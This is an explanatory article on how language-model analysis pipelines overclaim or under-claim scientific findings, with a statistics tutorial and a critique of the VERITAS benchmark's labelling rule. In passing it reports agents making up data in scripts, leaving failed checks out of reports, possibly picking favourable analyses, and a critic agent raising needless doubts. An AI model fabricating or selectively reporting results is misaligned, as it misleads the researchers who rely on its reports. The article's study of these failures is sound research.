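# Overclaiming and under-claiming in scientific conclusions written by language models

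## What counts as claiming too much or too little from data?

Language models can now carry out an entire data analysis. A researcher supplies a dataset and a hypothesis in plain English, and a system of one or more models, called an analysis pipeline, plans the analysis, writes and runs the code, and states a conclusion. This conclusion, called the verdict, is often a single word such as YES, NO or INCONCLUSIVE.

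A language model overclaims when its conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence supports, and under-claims when its conclusion is weaker. Under-claiming includes rejecting a hypothesis that the data support, declining to answer when the data would allow an answer, and leaving out a finding. Human researchers make both errors too, and most of the tools for recognising them come from statistics and are older than language models.

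### One hypothesis, from plan to text

*VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes a pipeline for medical images and includes the full record of one run. The hypothesis is that patients with dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease that enlarges and weakens the heart, have a lower ejection fraction than healthy people. Ejection fraction is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. The dataset contains MRI scans of 30 patients and 30 healthy controls.

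Three model agents, acting as principal investigator, imaging specialist and statistician, agreed on a plan. It specified the two groups, the measurement and a Welch t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally. An image model then outlined the chamber on every scan. A coding agent wrote a script that calculated volumes from the outlines and ejection fractions from the volumes, ran the test and saved the results. Ejection fractions averaged 18.6% in the patients and 61.2% in the controls, with a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻²⁹. The agents discussed these results and returned YES.

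Nobody would dispute that verdict. Most hypotheses are harder to judge, though, and the conclusion can fail to match the evidence at any of these steps.

A poor analysis plan can lead a model to claim too much. In an example from *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was asked whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with the purity of the sample in a cancer dataset. It noticed a few extreme points in the data, fitted a straight line anyway, and reported a highly significant association that depended on those points. A rank-based test, which extreme values cannot dominate, finds no significant association. The code ran without error and the conclusion followed from the p-value, so the mistake lay entirely in the choice of test. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that agents make plausible analyses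 so easy to produce that a claim can rest on whichever one gave a favourable result, while analyses that would have undermined it are never run or published. The paper does not measure how often this happens. Planning can also lead to claiming too little. When Stoffl and colleagues added a critic agent to the planning stage, it raised spurious doubts about feasibility, and the pipeline marked some testable hypotheses as untestable.

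The code is the next weak point. With small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 8.8% of the VERITAS runs that reached the statistics stage failed because the script made up data instead of measuring it. Automatic checks caught these failures. With GPT-5.2, the total failure rate at that stage was 4.3%, mostly because of incomplete output files. Measurement errors are harder to notice. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines studies in which a language model labels texts and a researcher tests a hypothesis on the labels. Mistakes in the labels can produce false positives with very small p-values and can hide or reverse strong effects, whereas random measurement error mostly affects borderline results.

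A model can misinterpret correct numbers when it draws a conclusion, the step before it writes the text. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had scientists check 102 statements from three reports by a system that alternates data analysis with literature search. The scientists could reproduce 85.5% of the statements from data analysis and found support for 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% of the statements that interpreted the two together were accurate. The sample is small, but the drop is large and occurs where the system interprets its results. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, describes one way this can happen. The models judged the outcome from report files written during the experiments and did not examine the raw logs, so early optimism carried over into the paper. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing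 by LLM Research Agents* (2026) uses the term "smoothing" for a similar drift in agents that summarise other people's documents.

### The statistical terms, in one small trial

In an invented trial, twenty people take a drug and twenty take a placebo. Resting heart rate averages 72 beats per minute (bpm) in the drug group and 70 bpm in the placebo group. The standard deviation, the typical spread around the average, is 8 bpm in each group.

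The effect size is how big the difference is. In raw units it is 2 bpm. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a version that can be compared across studies, Cohen's d, here 2/8 = 0.25. (In the cardiac example above, d was −6.15, which is enormous.)

The standard error of the 2 bpm difference, the amount by which such a difference typically varies from trial to trial, is 8 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 2.53 bpm. The observed difference is therefore 0.79 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.43. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the test were correct, including the hypothesis under test, which is usually the null hypothesis of no effect. So if the drug does nothing, 43% of trials like this would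 still show a gap of 2 bpm or more in either direction. This does not mean there is a 43% probability that the drug does nothing. Greenland and colleagues also count among the assumptions that nobody chose the analysis for its p-value, and Fa and Culjak expect agents to break that assumption.

The significance level, α, is a cut-off that the researcher sets in advance, usually at 0.05. A result is significant if its p-value is below α. A Type I error is a significant result when there is no effect. A valid test with α = 0.05 makes this error in 5% of the cases where the null hypothesis is true. A Type II error is a non-significant result when there is an effect.

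Power is the probability of avoiding a Type II error, and calculating it requires specifying an effect size. Suppose doctors would care about a change of 5 bpm or more, in either direction. Then 5 bpm is the smallest effect size of interest, or SESOI. With twenty people per group, the power to detect a true effect of 5 bpm is about 49%, so the trial would miss an effect that matters to doctors roughly half the time.

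The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.1 to 7.1 bpm. It contains every effect size that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject, including both zero and 5 bpm. Over many valid studies, 95% of such intervals contain the true effect. Reporting the interval seems to help readers. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that people who see intervals make fewer flat statements that an effect is present or absent than people who see only significance tests, though many still overstate how certain the interval is.

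### No effect worth having, or too few data

A pipeline that answered NO to "the drug changes heart rate" because p = 0.43 would be making a very common mistake. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, described a trial of two treatments for variceal bleeding (bleeding from swollen veins) that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference that the investigators considered worthwhile existed. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

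Altman and Bland also describe how this error long delayed recognition that fibrinolytic drugs, mostly streptokinase, worked after heart attacks. Only five of 24 randomised trials reached statistical significance, but the pooled results showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

Researchers still often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, despite thirty years of warnings. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, coded 599 articles from ten psychology journals, published in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 76% to 85% of articles that discuss a non-significant finding treat it as showing no effect. Between 4% and 8% raise the possibility that the effect exists and the study failed to find it. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) cites an examination of 135 "no effect" claims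 in economics, many of which rest on estimates that cannot rule out meaningful effects. Language models learn scientific prose from literature like this, so a conclusion that reads like a published one can still misinterpret the data.

An equivalence test separates the two meanings. An ordinary test starts from "there is no effect" and asks whether the data contradict it. An equivalence test starts from "there is an effect big enough to matter" and asks whether the data contradict that. The usual version, as Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets it out, consists of two one-sided tests. The researcher fixes a lower and an upper bound from the SESOI, here −5 and +5 bpm, and measures how far the observed difference lies from each, in standard errors:

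- against the lower bound: (2 − (−5)) / 2.53 = 2.77, p = 0.004
- against the upper bound: (2 − 5) / 2.53 = −1.19, p = 0.12

Both tests must be significant to conclude that the effect is too small to matter, and here the second is not. The small trial found no difference, but it did not rule out one large enough to matter, so the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE.

The same decision can come from a confidence interval. With α = 0.05, the effect counts as negligible when the 90% interval lies wholly between the bounds. (It is 90% and not 95% because each of the two one-sided tests uses up 5%.) Keeping the averages and the spread of the invented trial and changing only the number of people gives three different conclusions from the same 2 bpm:

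| People per group | p-value for "no difference" | 95% interval (bpm) | 90% interval (bpm) | Larger equivalence p-value | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.43 | −3.1 to 7.1 | −2.3 to 6.3 | 0.12 | Undetermined: too few data |
| 100 | 0.08 | −0.2 to 4.2 | 0.1 to 3.9 | 0.004 | No significant difference, and none worth having |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.7 to 3.3 | below 0.001 | A real difference, too small to matter |

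Lakens lists one more possible outcome, an effect that differs from zero and may well be large enough to matter. For example, a gap of 6 bpm with twenty people per group would have a 95% interval from 0.9 to 11.1.

Lakens works through a replication of a study in which people who had seen organic food judged moral wrongs more harshly. On a seven-point scale, the replication found averages of 5.25 in the control group (95 people) and 5.22 in the organic-food group (89 people). The bound was 0.384 points, an effect that the original study would have had a 33% chance of detecting. Both one-sided tests were significant, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.004. The results therefore justified rejecting effects larger than 0.384 points, which is a stronger conclusion than that the replication failed to find the effect.

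The conclusion depends heavily on the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI). Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, say there is no universal rule for choosing it, and suggest asking questions such as what result would change clinical practice. Lakens suggests that fields without theoretical or practical limits use the smallest effect that the study has the resources to detect. That is workable, but it bases the SESOI on the study's resources rather than on which effects matter. Smaller bounds also require larger samples. For 80% power when the true effect is zero, Lakens calculates 70 people per group for a bound of d = 0.5, 191 for 0.3, and 1,713 for 0.1.

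The cardiac run shows how the choice of SESOI can affect a conclusion. Its planning agents used d = 0.5, for which 30 patients and 30 controls give a power of 0.48. The benchmark's own setting for the same hypothesis was d = 0.8, which gives a power of 0.86. If the result had been non-significant, the sample would have been too small to conclude anything under the first setting but large enough to refute the hypothesis under the second. The effect was so large that the choice made no difference here, but in general a SESOI chosen after seeing the result could be picked to give either answer. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* (Lakens, Scheel and Isager, 2018) describes a range of ways to choose one. The labels that VERITAS assigns to evidence derive directly from the paper's scheme for combining the two kinds of test.

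High power does not fully replace an equivalence test, however. Greenland and colleagues warn that a non-significant result from a study with 90% power can still fit the alternative better than it fits the null. In the invented trial, 54 people per group would give 90% power to detect a difference of 5 bpm. Suppose the observed difference is 2.9 bpm. The p-value for no effect is 0.06, so the result is not significant. But the p-value for a true effect of 5 bpm is 0.18, so the data are more compatible with an effect that matters than with none. An equivalence test would return "undetermined", while a rule based on power, such as the VERITAS labelling rule, would label the hypothesis refuted.

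### Unsupported and untrue

Whether a verdict matches the statistics that the system itself produced is easily confused with whether it is true. A verdict can match those statistics and still be false, or be true even though it doesn't match them.

| | The verdict is true | The verdict is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The system's own statistics support it** | YES to a lower ejection fraction in cardiomyopathy, with p near 10⁻²⁹ | YES to a link between mutations and tumour purity, after the wrong test |
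| **The system's own statistics do not support it** | YES to a well-known medical fact, after the analysis code failed | NO to streptokinase, from one trial too small to tell |

Many results fall in the lower left cell. Stoffl and colleagues compared VERITAS with simpler set-ups in which a single model did all the work. On the hardest tier, hypotheses that need multivariate statistical models, those set-ups gave up to 92% correct verdicts, but none of their analyses yielded the correct evidence label. The tier has only five hypotheses, so the 92% is an unreliable estimate. The mismatch is still hard to explain unless the models were guessing or drawing on what they had learned in training. One of the hypotheses concerns a genetic marker and survival in brain cancer, which a model could plausibly know about from the medical literature. Such knowledge would not help with hypotheses that nobody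 has tested before, which are the kind a scientific pipeline is meant to test.

Cases in the upper right cell are harder to catch, because the verdict agrees with the system's own p-value. Miao and colleagues built a benchmark of 425 hypothesis tests on real data, where the system has to choose the method itself. On the harder half, GPT-5.4 reached the right decision in 58.3% of attempts, but only 30.5% of attempts had both the right decision and a p-value close to the expert reference. So nearly half of its right decisions came with a p-value that wasn't close to the reference. Some of those analyses may have been defensible alternatives, since Miao and colleagues accept that several procedures can suit the same question, but probably not all of them were.

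In these benchmarks, "true" means matching a reference answer that experts computed or checked, usually from the same dataset. Stoffl and colleagues acknowledge that their reference answers may hold for the dataset but not for patients in general.

Some studies of overclaiming measure whether a conclusion is true, and others measure whether it follows from sound statistics. Their rates are not comparable until it is clear which one each study measured. Someone about to act on a single finding cares mainly about whether it is true, but someone deciding whether to trust a pipeline with an open question has no reference answer and can only check whether the pipeline's conclusions follow from sound statistics.

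### How a pipeline says too little

The most direct under-claim is a false refutation, where the system declares a hypothesis refuted but the reference answer is different. One VERITAS hypothesis holds that brain tumour patients live longer when surgeons remove the whole visible tumour. The reference label is SUPPORTED, and the GPT-5.2 version of the pipeline reached the same verdict. The version with open-weight models most often answered NO over ten runs. Its own statistics also most often pointed to a refutation, so this verdict belongs in the upper right cell (supported and false). False refutations can also belong in the lower right cell, when a system treats a small, non-significant study as proof of no effect.

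Needless abstention means answering "uncertain" or "inconclusive" when the data are good enough for an answer. The VERITAS benchmark includes the reverse of the cardiac hypothesis, that patients with dilated cardiomyopathy have a *higher* ejection fraction. The data show a gap of more than 40 percentage points in the opposite direction, so the correct answer is NO. The statistics from the GPT-5.2 version earned the label REFUTED, but its most common verdict was still INCONCLUSIVE. Across the benchmark's twelve negative hypotheses, it gave the right verdict 58.9% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the much smaller open-weight models. It was right 98.1% of the time on the six hypotheses where there really were too few data. Abstaining is an error only when the evidence could have settled the question, so a count of inconclusive answers cannot show whether a system abstains too often.

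The last form is omission, where the analysis supports a finding that the report leaves out. Omissions are hard to count because someone first has to list what the analysis could have established. The problem does not arise in a benchmark that requires a verdict on every hypothesis. The closest equivalent in VERITAS is a run that fails before reaching a verdict. Counting those runs as errors lowers verdict accuracy from 81.0% to 75.6% with GPT-5.2, and from 71.4% to 58.8% with the open-weight models.

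A report under-claims if it omits a supported finding, and overclaims if it omits a failed check or a null result, because the remaining results then look stronger than they are. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes agents that overclaimed in this way. When the results showed clear failures, the agents reported the headline positive indicators and left out the fundamental problems.

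## How can a conclusion be checked against the statistics behind it?

VERITAS checks whether a verdict follows from the pipeline's own statistics by using a fixed rule that turns a few of them into an evidence label. Its overclaim and false-refutation rates both depend on that label, so readers need to know how the rule works to understand what either rate measures.

### The labelling rule

The rule takes a p-value, the direction of the effect, the sample sizes and the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI). The evaluation code first calculates the study's power to detect an effect as large as the SESOI. It then works through three steps, with a significance level of 0.05 and a required power of 0.80:

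1. If the dataset cannot test the hypothesis, or the statistical output is unusable, the label is INVALID. For example, one hypothesis concerns the size of the heart's left atrium, which the cardiac dataset does not outline. Unusable output includes p-values above 1 and confidence intervals that do not contain their own estimate.
2. If the p-value is below 0.05, the direction decides. An effect in the direction that the hypothesis claims earns SUPPORTED, and an effect in the opposite direction earns REFUTED.
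3. If the p-value is 0.05 or higher, power decides. The label is REFUTED if power is at least 0.80, and UNDERPOWERED if it is lower.

For comparisons of groups, the code determines the direction of the effect from the group averages. The sign of the effect size is less reliable because, for some tests, it depends on which group the software treats as first.

Stoffl and colleagues produced the reference labels by applying the same rule to their own analysis of each hypothesis. That analysis used a standard test for each type of question and reference outlines of the hearts and tumours instead of the pipeline's outlines.

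The agents that give the verdict discuss the statistics and write down a verdict and a label of their own, without seeing the label that the evaluation code computes. If they saw the computed label, they could copy it, and comparing it with their verdict would reveal nothing about how they interpret statistics.

The agents' instructions do include most of the rule, though. An agent should answer YES when the p-value is below 0.05 and the effect has the claimed direction, and INCONCLUSIVE only when the result is non-significant and the planning stage found the study underpowered. An overclaim in this benchmark can therefore be a failure to follow instructions.

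The second instruction can conflict with the benchmark's own labels. The planning stage always calculates power for a medium effect, while the evaluation code uses a smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) set separately for each hypothesis. In the ejection-fraction run, this gave a power of 0.48 at the planning stage and 0.86 in the evaluation, and all 22 comparisons of two cardiac groups have the same gap. If the result is non-significant, an agent that follows its instructions exactly will answer INCONCLUSIVE, and the benchmark will count that as wrong because the computed label is REFUTED.

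This mismatch may explain some of the needless abstentions. For example, one hypothesis is that patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, have a smaller main pumping chamber than healthy people. The reference label is REFUTED, but both the GPT-5.2 version and the open-weight version most often answered INCONCLUSIVE. But the mismatch can't explain the INCONCLUSIVE verdicts on the reversed ejection-fraction hypothesis. The difference in that case was highly significant in the opposite direction from the one predicted, and the correct answer under the instructions is NO.

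### Power for two groups

For a comparison of two averages, the calculation has two steps:

λ = d × √(n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂))

power ≈ Φ(λ − t)

Here d is the SESOI in standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. λ is roughly the test statistic to expect if the true effect equals d. To be significant, the statistic must exceed the critical value t, which is close to 2 for samples of this size. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The exact calculation uses a slightly different distribution, but it gives the same results to two decimal places in the examples below.

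With 30 patients in each group and d = 0.8:

- λ = 0.8 × √(900/60) = 3.10
- power ≈ Φ(3.10 − 2.00) = Φ(1.10) = 0.86

This is above 0.80, so a non-significant result earns REFUTED.

The second example comes from the brain tumour data. The hypothesis is that tumours missing two particular chromosome arms have a smaller share of tissue that lights up under contrast dye. Only 13 patients have such tumours and 86 do not. The SESOI is 0.5:

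- λ = 0.5 × √(1,118/99) = 1.68
- power ≈ Φ(1.68 − 1.98) = Φ(−0.30) = 0.38

A non-significant result here is labeled UNDERPOWERED. The study has 99 patients, more than the 60 in the cardiac example, but its small group limits what it can detect. Groups of 13 and 86 give about as much power as two groups of 23. Doubling the larger group would raise the power only to 0.41, while doubling the smaller one would raise it to 0.60.

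For correlations, VERITAS uses a similar approximation, with a standard smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) of r = 0.3. The power to detect a correlation of that size is 0.36 with 30 people, 0.65 with 60 and 0.96 with 150.

### What each error rate counts

Stoffl and colleagues define four of their diagnostic rates as follows:

| Metric | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaim rate | YES verdicts whose computed label is not SUPPORTED | All YES verdicts |
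| False-refutation rate | REFUTED labels where the reference label is different | All REFUTED labels |
| Hallucinated significance | YES verdicts with a p-value of 0.05 or more, or with no p-value | Not specified |
| Evidence grounding rate | Runs that report the test, the size of each group, the effect size and the p-value | All runs, including failed ones |

The overclaim rate compares the verdict with the label computed from the system's own statistics. The false-refutation rate compares that label, not the verdict, with the reference answer. It therefore depends only on the plan, the measurements and the code, and not on how cautiously or boldly the agents interpret the results.

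Some possible runs show how the two metrics behave:

| Verdict | Computed label | Reference label | Overclaim? | False refutation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YES | INVALID | SUPPORTED | Yes | No |
| YES | REFUTED | SUPPORTED | Yes | Yes |
| NO | REFUTED | SUPPORTED | No | Yes |
| YES | SUPPORTED | REFUTED | No | No |
| INCONCLUSIVE | REFUTED | REFUTED | No | No |

In the first row, the verdict is correct but the system has no usable statistics to support it. This seems to be common. With GPT-5.2, 20.0% of YES verdicts were overclaims but the rate of hallucinated significance was only 0.4%, so nearly all the overclaims came with a p-value below 0.05. On five brain tumour hypotheses, the most common verdict was YES, the most common label was INVALID, and the reference label was SUPPORTED. A better coding agent could lower the overclaim rate in such cases without changing any verdicts.

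The second row, a single run that counts as both errors, shows that the two rates are not opposite ends of one scale.

The third row matches a case that Stoffl and colleagues analyse in detail. The hypothesis is that brain tumours without a mutation in the IDH gene have more tissue that lights up under contrast dye than tumours with one. This is one of the strongest effects in the benchmark, with a p-value near 10⁻²⁸. In four of five runs, the agents adjusted for tumour grade, a measure of how aggressive a tumour is. Tumours without the mutation are mostly of the highest grade, and high-grade tumours light up the most, so the adjustment removed the effect the hypothesis was about. The p-value rose to 0.59, and with almost 500 patients the power was above 0.99. The pipeline returned NO with the label REFUTED, a verdict that followed from the statistics but was wrong because the statistics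 were wrong.

Neither metric counts the errors in the last two rows. The fourth row is a false claim from a bad analysis, like the mutation example from Miao and colleagues, and the fifth is a needless abstention. A system could make both errors often and still have low overclaim and false-refutation rates. Measuring the accuracy of its verdicts against the reference answers would reveal these errors.

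Comparing accuracy figures can mislead when their denominators differ. Stoffl and colleagues report that verdicts are right more often than labels, and conclude that writing the statistical code is harder for the system than interpreting its output. But the verdict figure leaves out runs that ended without a verdict, while the label figure covers all 590 runs on testable hypotheses. If runs without a verdict count as errors, the open-weight models get 58.8% of verdicts and 63.4% of labels right, while GPT-5.2 gets 75.6% of verdicts and 70.0% of labels right. So the conclusion holds for GPT-5.2 but not clearly for the open-weight models.

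Another diagnostic, "literal p-value assignment", is less informative than its name suggests. The main text describes it as models writing p-values into the code when they should have calculated them, which would be fabrication. But the formal definition only requires a text search to find the significance threshold of 0.05 as a fixed number in the script, and scripts that calculate their p-values properly routinely contain that number too.

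Only one of the four metrics in the first table, the false-refutation rate, needs a reference answer. The other three are useful outside a benchmark because someone using a pipeline on an open question could calculate them, but they don't measure how often the pipeline's refutations are false.

### How much depends on the SESOI

VERITAS has three settings for the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) when comparing two groups: strict (d = 0.2), standard (0.5) and loose (0.8). To reach a power of 0.80, a study with equal groups needs about 394 people per group under the strict setting, 64 under the standard one and 26 under the loose one. The cardiac groups, with 30 patients each, are large enough only under the loose setting.

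Stoffl and colleagues tested how the choice affects the reference labels by applying each setting to the whole benchmark:

| Setting | SUPPORTED | REFUTED | UNDERPOWERED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| Standard | 32 | 19 | 8 |
| Loose | 32 | 23 | 4 |

The remaining five hypotheses are untestable. Changing the setting from strict to loose moves nine hypotheses from UNDERPOWERED to REFUTED, with no change in the data. Those nine are a third of the 27 testable hypotheses that are not SUPPORTED.

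SUPPORTED stays at 32 because the rule uses power only when a result is non-significant. The overclaim rate depends only on whether a label is SUPPORTED, so the SESOI doesn't affect it either. The SESOI does affect the false-refutation rate, because it changes both how many REFUTED labels the system receives and how many of them match the reference. A comparison of two systems' false-refutation rates is therefore specific to the chosen SESOI.

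Stoffl and colleagues say the loose setting is meant for hypotheses with large effects, but expecting a large effect doesn't justify ignoring smaller ones. In the ejection-fraction example, 0.8 standard deviations is about 5.5 percentage points, so under the rule, any smaller gap counts as not worth detecting. Stoffl and colleagues acknowledge that medical fields may need their own thresholds.

The UNDERPOWERED label distinguishes studies too small to test a hypothesis from those that refute it. Counting reference answers with this label as REFUTED raised label accuracy by 3.6 percentage points with the open-weight models and by 1.7 points with GPT-5.2.

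### Is a non-significant result with high power a refutation?

The previous section's heart-rate example showed that a study with 90% power can produce a non-significant result that fits a meaningful effect better than no effect. The same can happen with the settings VERITAS uses for its cardiac hypotheses.

Suppose a study has 30 patients in each group and a smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) of 0.8, and the observed difference is d = 0.5 in the claimed direction.

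- The test for any difference gives 0.5 × √15 = 1.94, with a p-value of 0.06. This is not significant.
- The power to detect d = 0.8 is 0.86, so the rule gives REFUTED.
- An equivalence test against 0.8 gives (0.5 − 0.8) × √15 = −1.16, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.12, so it does not rule out an effect of 0.8.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 1.02. The observed difference is closer to 0.8 than to zero, so the data fit an effect of 0.8 better than no effect. "Refuted" is therefore the wrong word for this result, and a pipeline that followed the rule and answered NO would be under-claiming.

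Statisticians have long known about this problem. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended power calculations for interpreting non-significant results. Two of those journals had a policy of asking for them. Hoenig and Heisey distinguish several versions of the practice.

The best-known version is "observed power", the power to detect an effect exactly as large as the one the study observed. It adds no information beyond the p-value, which fully determines it. A result with a p-value of 0.05 has an observed power of about one half, and a higher p-value means lower observed power. Among non-significant results, the one with the highest observed power is therefore the closest to significance, so researchers who treat high observed power as support for "no effect" have the evidence backwards.

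VERITAS does not calculate power from the observed effect. Stoffl and colleagues cite the criticism of that practice and respond that they calculate power in two places. The planning agents use a fixed medium effect before they have any results, and the evaluation code uses the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) assigned to the hypothesis. This response fully answers the criticism of observed power.

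Hoenig and Heisey also object to power calculated at a preset effect size. In their numerical example, a study observes an average of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255. The result just misses significance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. A true average of 4 lies inside the interval, so the data do not reject it. Yet the power to detect an average of 4 is 0.974, so someone reasoning from power would conclude that the true average is almost certainly not 4, because the study would have detected it.

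This is a mistake because power describes what researchers could expect a study to find before they ran it. Once there are results, the observed difference provides information that the power calculation doesn't include. In the cardiac design, an observed d of 0 and an observed d of 0.5 get the same label, although only the first is good evidence against an effect of 0.8.

The rule can also label a hypothesis refuted and then supported as the evidence for an effect steadily gets stronger. For example, suppose three studies all observe d = 0.5, with a SESOI of 0.8. With 20 patients per group, the p-value is 0.12 and the power is 0.69, so the label is UNDERPOWERED. With 30 per group, the p-value falls to 0.06 and the power rises to 0.86, so the label is REFUTED. With 35 per group, the p-value is 0.04 and the label is SUPPORTED.

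Hoenig and Heisey trace the underlying problem to a 1987 paper by Donald Schuirmann, who compared the power approach with equivalence testing and found its decision region "essentially upside down". More data should make it easier to conclude that an effect is negligible. Under the power approach it gets harder, because in a larger study even a small difference becomes significant. The table shows this for a SESOI of 0.8, counting only differences in the claimed direction:

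| Patients per group | Power at d = 0.8 | Largest observed d that VERITAS labels REFUTED | Largest observed d that an equivalence test finds negligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.69 | None | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 120 | above 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.59 |

With 30 patients per group, VERITAS refutes too readily. When the observed d is between 0.37 and 0.52, it refutes claims that an equivalence test would not. With 20 per group, it is too reluctant to refute, and would return UNDERPOWERED even if the two groups had identical averages, although an equivalence test would rule out an effect of 0.8. With 60 or more per group, it gives SUPPORTED to some effects that would be too small to matter under an equivalence test.

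The power approach can be defended because it limits the risk of wrongly refuting a hypothesis. In any study that meets the 0.80 requirement, a true effect as large as the SESOI will lead to REFUTED at most 20% of the time, and 14% of the time with 30 patients per group. The statistician Jacob Cohen argued similarly in 1988 that a researcher could accept the null hypothesis at a known risk. Hoenig and Heisey reply that this risk is fixed before the study and ignores what the study found. The limit still holds across many studies, though it is weaker than the 5% that an equivalence test offers. It might be acceptable for screening a long list of hypotheses, but not for telling a researcher that one particular hypothesis is refuted.

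Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) disputes the blanket rejection of power calculated after data collection. It argues that researchers are not always justified in treating power as desirable before a study but suspect after it. It also cites a 2024 warning by Giner-Sorolla and colleagues that objections to observed power do not apply to every power analysis done after data collection. This supports the distinction Stoffl and colleagues draw. But even when everyone agrees on how to calculate power, high power and a nonsignificant result do not justify calling a claim "refuted".

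A simple fix would be to replace the power requirement in the third step with an equivalence test. The evaluation code could then give REFUTED only if the data rule out an effect as large as the SESOI in the claimed direction. The runs that VERITAS counts as grounded already include the effect size and the group sizes, which are enough for an approximate test when the hypothesis compares two averages. Reversed hypotheses such as "patients with dilated cardiomyopathy have a higher ejection fraction" would keep the label REFUTED, because their effects are significant in the opposite direction.

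### What it takes to earn SUPPORTED

The rule requires much less to call a hypothesis supported than to call it refuted. A p-value below 0.05 and an effect in the predicted direction are enough, regardless of the effect's size or the study's power.

In one of the two example runs that Stoffl and colleagues present, the hypothesis is that patients with the most aggressive brain tumours live longer if the tumour carries a chemical mark called MGMT methylation. After adjusting for age and extent of surgery, the pipeline found a hazard ratio of 0.712 (p = 0.023), meaning that patients with the mark died at a rate about 29% lower. The hypothesis was labelled SUPPORTED, although the estimated effect is smaller than the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI), which was set at a hazard ratio of 1.5, equivalent to 0.67 for a protective factor. The confidence interval, from 0.532 to 0.954, is consistent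 with a reduction in the death rate of anywhere from about 47% to about 5%.

SUPPORTED is still a fair label if the claim is only that some association exists, and many of the benchmark's hypotheses are only about whether one group has "significantly" higher values than another. Reading the label as "there is an effect that matters" would be an overclaim.

A comparison with low power can also be labeled SUPPORTED. The benchmark includes a survival comparison of 28 patients who have an IDH mutation with 368 who do not. Stoffl and colleagues designed it as an underpowered case, with a power of 0.72, but its reference label in their per-hypothesis results table is SUPPORTED. The rule allows this, although they note that low power inflates estimates of effect size.

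In a separate test, they ran the original ejection-fraction hypothesis 100 times with the open-weight models, and five runs received UNDERPOWERED instead of SUPPORTED. They attribute this to small differences in the power estimates. That explanation seems to conflict with the rule, under which power doesn't matter once a result is significant. Five of the 100 runs also failed to complete, and these may be the same five.

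Finally, the rule uses one p-value and ignores how the system arrived at it. If there is no effect, a single planned test will produce a false SUPPORTED 2.5% of the time, because half of the 5% of false positives point in the wrong direction. Reporting the best of five independent tests would raise that to about 12%. VERITAS has some protection against this, since the agents choose the test before they see any results and a critic agent checks the code for undeclared changes. But the agents may switch to another valid test if the data violate the first one's assumptions, and they see the output of each script before they write the next. On the brain tumour hypotheses, GPT-5.2 ran code an average of 6.4 times in the statistics stage. Stoffl and colleagues describe the extra runs as refinements, such as diagnostic plots and better coding of variables, and they report no sign that the agents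 were searching for significance. If an agent did reach SUPPORTED by searching, the overclaim rate would not count the resulting YES.

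## Does cutting overclaims have to raise false refutations?

A system can make fewer overclaims by requiring more evidence before it answers YES, but it will then also reject more true hypotheses. It can avoid this trade-off by getting better at telling true hypotheses from false ones, which reduces both errors.

So if one system overclaims and another wrongly refutes, that doesn't prove they have different thresholds. In VERITAS, for instance, 24.2% of the REFUTED labels were wrong with the open-weight models and 12.6% with GPT-5.2, and Stoffl and colleagues attribute the gap to weaker code rather than caution. A different mix of hypotheses can also cause the difference.

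### Threshold and discrimination

Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, measures threshold and discrimination separately. Suppose a system gives every hypothesis an evidence score and answers YES when the score is above a threshold. True hypotheses tend to score higher than false ones, but the scores overlap. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) explain in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that this overlap causes mistakes wherever the threshold lies, and that lowering the threshold to miss fewer true hypotheses always lets in more false ones.

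In the simplest version, the scores of true and false hypotheses follow two normal curves with the same spread. Two rates are then enough to calculate everything else. The detection rate, H, is the share of true hypotheses that get a YES, and the false-positive rate, F, is the share of false hypotheses that do.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the means of the two curves, in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between those means. A positive c means the system is biased against answering YES, and a negative c means it is biased toward answering YES.

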